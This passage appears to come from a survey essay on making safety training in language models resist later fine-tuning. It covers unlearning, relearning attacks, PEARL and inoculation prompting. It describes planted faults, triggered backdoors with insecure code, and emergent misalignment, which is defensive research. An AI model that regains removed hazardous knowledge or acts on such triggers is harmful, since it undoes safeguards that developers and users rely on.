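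A developer who filters training data has to decide what to remove before pretraining, and gets only a model that lacks the filtered subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers what the model learns about an unwanted subject into particular weights, which the developer can then delete. The developer could keep a copy with those weights in place for trusted users. After the weights were deleted, the model took as many steps to relearn the subject as a model trained on strictly filtered data.

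### Ignorance is not canalized safety

A filtered model takes a long time to retrain because it has to learn the subject from the beginning, like model C in the earlier example, which never had the habit of recommending one brand of car. Filtering therefore shows how slow relearning should be after true removal, but it gives the model nothing that resists learning. A model with canalized safety would keep behaving safely when someone changed its weights, whether or not it knew the subject.

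O'Brien and colleagues showed the difference with 1,000 questions based on summaries of research papers. The filtered models lacked the facts but had no tendency to avoid using them, so they did well when the prompt included the summary containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped the models from using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards still worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the summaries with the questions.

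Filtering seems even less useful against harmful tendencies than against harmful knowledge. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights and found that those shown only safe text were the least safe before instruction training. A model that has never read a harmful request has had no chance to learn to refuse one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that facts are easier to filter because they are precise and come from a small share of documents. A model can be willing to help with anything without having learned such facts.

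### Harder to teach than a model that never learned

If filtering only leaves a model ignorant of a subject, a stronger method would make it slower to learn that subject later than a model trained on filtered data alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report such a result in *DETER*. They removed the most medical 20% of a set of web text and pretrained models with up to 1 billion weights on the rest. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. This step made the models worse at predicting medical text, and the ordinary steps that followed could repair any damage to other subjects.

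They then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows the results for the largest models. Extra loss is measured before this fine-tuning, relative to the unfiltered model.

| Method | Extra loss on medical questions | Extra loss on biology questions | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
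| Filtering individual tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression during pretraining made the model about 20 times slower to catch up than filtering alone. The suppressed model had further to go because it started out worse at medicine, but that can't fully explain the difference. The model treated with RMU was even worse on medical questions and still caught up almost as fast as the filtered one. The slowdown was about 3 times in models with 113 million weights and grew with model size.

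Of the results on unwanted knowledge, this comes closest to buffering, because the model resisted training aimed directly at the subject. But Glarou and Jaggi didn't measure how far the relevant weights moved. The resistance was also small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted training for far longer, but they had to answer difficult questions, whereas these models only had to predict medical text. A model may get much better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style.

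### Does it matter when training intervenes?

The idea that early training has lasting effects goes back at least to *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017). In animals, a critical period is a stage of early life when poor sensory input does permanent harm. For example, a kitten that has one eye covered during this stage may never see properly with that eye.

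Achille and colleagues trained networks to recognize objects in small photographs, first on blurred versions and then for 160 passes through the clear ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error rate was as much as three times the normal rate. Blurring the images for 40 passes later in training did little or no harm.

However, networks recovered fully after early training on upside-down images or scrambled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, probably because the network learned nothing from noise but learned from blurred images that images contain no fine detail.

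Achille and colleagues found that a long initial period of training on blurred images left the networks' middle layers underdeveloped, and later training didn't correct this. Entrenchment is a plausible explanation, since the upper layers had adapted to the middle layers' output. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in much simpler networks, where features learned from different sources compete, so they don't require anything specific to brains or even a complicated network.

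Training a model to refuse harmful requests is probably more like changing the labels than blurring the images, because it changes what the model does with features it already has. Critical periods therefore give little reason to think that safety training has to come first.

To test whether timing matters, Sam and colleagues pretrained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. The safety data included refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger. When the models generated text in the usual way, those that first saw safety data at the 20% mark were the safest after further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

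The best time was different when the developer used extra safety checks. In some versions, the models learned to predict a tag that marked harmful text, so a search procedure could compare several continuations and drop those most likely to lead to the tag. The search worked best when the tags had been in the data from the start.

An earlier start also meant more safety data, so the experiment didn't completely isolate the effect of timing. But more data didn't consistently make the models safer. Sam and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that safety training may become more firmly tied to concepts the model has already formed, which would be a kind of entrenchment.

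Glarou and Jaggi kept the number of suppression steps fixed and found that starting suppression later made medicine harder to relearn. In models with 521 million weights, suppression from the beginning still gave about 85% of the resistance to relearning that came from starting 60% of the way through training, and it did less harm to biology and general knowledge. They think early suppression can disrupt features that medicine shares with other subjects, because the model hasn't yet separated them.

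Other researchers have tried to give models good tendencies by adding documents about AI to their training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes synthetic documents in which an AI faces a dilemma and acts either well or badly. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), models pretrained on such documents behaved better or worse accordingly, and the difference persisted through later training. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence for adding documents between pretraining and post-training. Some effects lasted through reinforcement learning, while others tended to disappear when the model learned to reason.

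The evidence only partly supports the prediction that interventions become less effective the later they start, as they would if outcomes simply became more fixed with time. Keeping knowledge out during pretraining works better than suppressing it afterwards, but within pretraining the earliest intervention is often not the most durable.

### Copying the answers without the old weights

Most developers already have a trained model and can't afford to retrain it from scratch. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* whether training such a model to answer like one that lacks certain knowledge would truly remove that knowledge.

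Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then used distillation, training the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new network that had copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

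This is strong evidence that you can't tell from a model's outputs whether unlearning has worked. A good explanation is that once the bilingual model matched the outputs, there was almost no loss left to push training to remove whatever else its weights held about Korean. The new network's weights held nothing about Korean to begin with.

In practice there is no model without the unwanted knowledge to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. Training a new network to copy it still made relearning much slower. The result depended on how well the unlearning worked. RMU damaged the arithmetic model's useful skills more than another method did, and the network trained to copy the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

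Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried resetting the old one only partly. Their method, UNDO, changes the unlearned weights to

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned model's outputs.

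Larger values of α slowed relearning but required more training to repair the model. At its strongest, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

The results were weaker for Google's Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed the model's relearning of hazardous biology and computer security knowledge, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair stage was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with more data and computation might do better, though the team hasn't shown this on a large model.

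### Changes that retraining tends not to reverse

Another approach needs less computation because it keeps the original weights, but it targets the internal activity to disrupt more carefully. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how Llama-3.1-8B's activity varied across texts it was supposed to forget. A few directions, called the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, while thousands of minor components each accounted for very little.

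Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in minor components. Xiao and colleagues' simplified theory predicts that the share reversed after T steps is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is how much activity varies in that direction and c is a constant. If cT is 0.03, retraining reverses 95% of the change in a direction with a variance of 100, but only 3% in a direction with a variance of 1.

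Their method removes the dominant components from the measured activity before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to use the minor ones. Like Deeb and Roger, they retrained each model on 80% of the forgotten facts and tested it on the other 20%. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining. The basic method tries to make the output of certain layers unrelated to their original output. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant components from the gradients.

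| Unlearning method | Computer security | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| With minor components | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With both | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Targeting minor components helped only slightly on its own, and CIR helped more. Together they kept accuracy close to chance and lowered the MMLU score by only about a point. Removing random directions instead of dominant ones gave worse results, so the choice of directions seems to matter.

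Xiao and colleagues think that dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, while minor ones carry details of particular texts. If so, retraining on some of the forgotten facts would restore what they share with the others but give little signal about the others' remaining details. Those details would stay forgotten because training puts little pressure on them, which is also how a backdoor can survive. The protection may not hold against an attacker who retrains the model on the missing facts themselves, which would supply the signal, but this test doesn't cover that case.

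### Practice at stopping partway

Ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model may get little practice at correcting itself once it has started to misbehave. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues introduce PEARL, a method that provides this practice.

PEARL first collects bad answers from the faulty model and cuts them off at random points. During reinforcement learning, the model writes some answers from scratch and continues others from these cut-off answers. Only the newly written text affects the update. For each starting point, the method compares the rewards of several attempts and makes the above-average ones more likely.

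He and his colleagues tested this on two planted faults. The first was following wrong hints in multiple-choice questions. They measured how often a hint changed a correct answer to the suggested wrong one. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the rate was 70.3% after planting, 6.0% after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, 6.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 1.7% after PEARL. The original model's rate was 26.1%, so PEARL made the model more resistant to hints than it had been before the fault was planted.

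They then tested whether the fault would come back after training the model again on the data that had caused it and, separately, after training it on 6,000 harmless reasoning examples. After the reasoning examples, the fault rate rose to 11.5% for supervised fine-tuning, 12.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 3.8% for PEARL.

Retraining on the original data raised the rate for all three methods. PEARL held up best in GPT-OSS-20B, but in the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL when there was more retraining data. So a model that behaves better at first can still be easier to corrupt.

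The second fault was general misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The misaligned share of answers fell from 29.5% to 3.6% after supervised fine-tuning and to almost zero after PEARL. Training on 6,000 more examples of insecure code raised the share to 17.4% in the models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. In the PEARL models it stayed close to zero, even with 18,000 examples.

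These results suggest that faults often survived simpler training because that training rarely reached the states in which they could restart. PEARL takes more compute than supervised fine-tuning because the model must generate several attempts from each starting point. It also requires examples of the bad behavior, so it can't remove a fault that nobody has noticed. Adding more partial answers didn't always help. With only four attempts per starting point, using two partial answers per prompt instead of one made the suppression less durable.

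### Changing what training generalizes

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning an unwanted behavior in the first place. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and left it out afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

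The researchers suggest that the instruction works by making the Spanish less surprising. If a model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.001, its loss on that word is 6.9. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05, and training puts much less pressure on the model to make Spanish the default. The meaning of the instruction matters. After the researchers taught another model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" had much the same effect.

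A single instruction describing the model as malicious greatly reduced the general misalignment caused by training on three different datasets. In another test, half of the training examples contained a trigger and insecure code. An instruction describing the model as malicious only when the prompt contained an unusual token largely prevented the trigger from causing misalignment, even though the instruction didn't identify the token.

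The method takes almost no extra effort, but the developer has to anticipate the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues could also bring the trait back fairly easily with certain prompts, so the model had still learned to show it under some conditions. They used only supervised fine-tuning, and small changes in wording sometimes made a large difference. The results support the idea that good behavior can be protected by removing the training pressure to change it, but they don't show that the protection would survive later training without the instruction.

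A 2026 proposal aims to provide that kind of protection by separating traits that tend to appear together. It first trains a small LoRA adapter on bad medical advice, which makes the model broadly misaligned, and then freezes the adapter. Next it trains the original weights until the model with the adapter answers ordinary questions as it did before the adapter was added. Training alternates between batches with and without the adapter, so that the model also behaves normally without it. The procedure then repeats with a new adapter.

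After five rounds of the procedure on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuning it on bad advice still taught it to give bad advice, but caused less misalignment elsewhere. The procedure had used only the medical data.

| Later fine-tuning data | Bad advice on that subject, before → after | General misalignment, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 56% → 46% | 26% → 11% |
| Financial advice | 90.3% → 91.9% | 50.9% → 26% |
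| Sports advice | 89.5% → 90.8% | 21.5% → 8.9% |

This method comes closest of these to creating buffering on purpose, because it disturbs the weights during training and rewards the model for behaving the same way anyway. Simulated RNA molecules that evolved to hold their shape under small disturbances similarly became less sensitive to mutation. However, the method gave only partial protection in a proof-of-concept experiment on one small model, and its effects on the model's other good behavior are still unknown.
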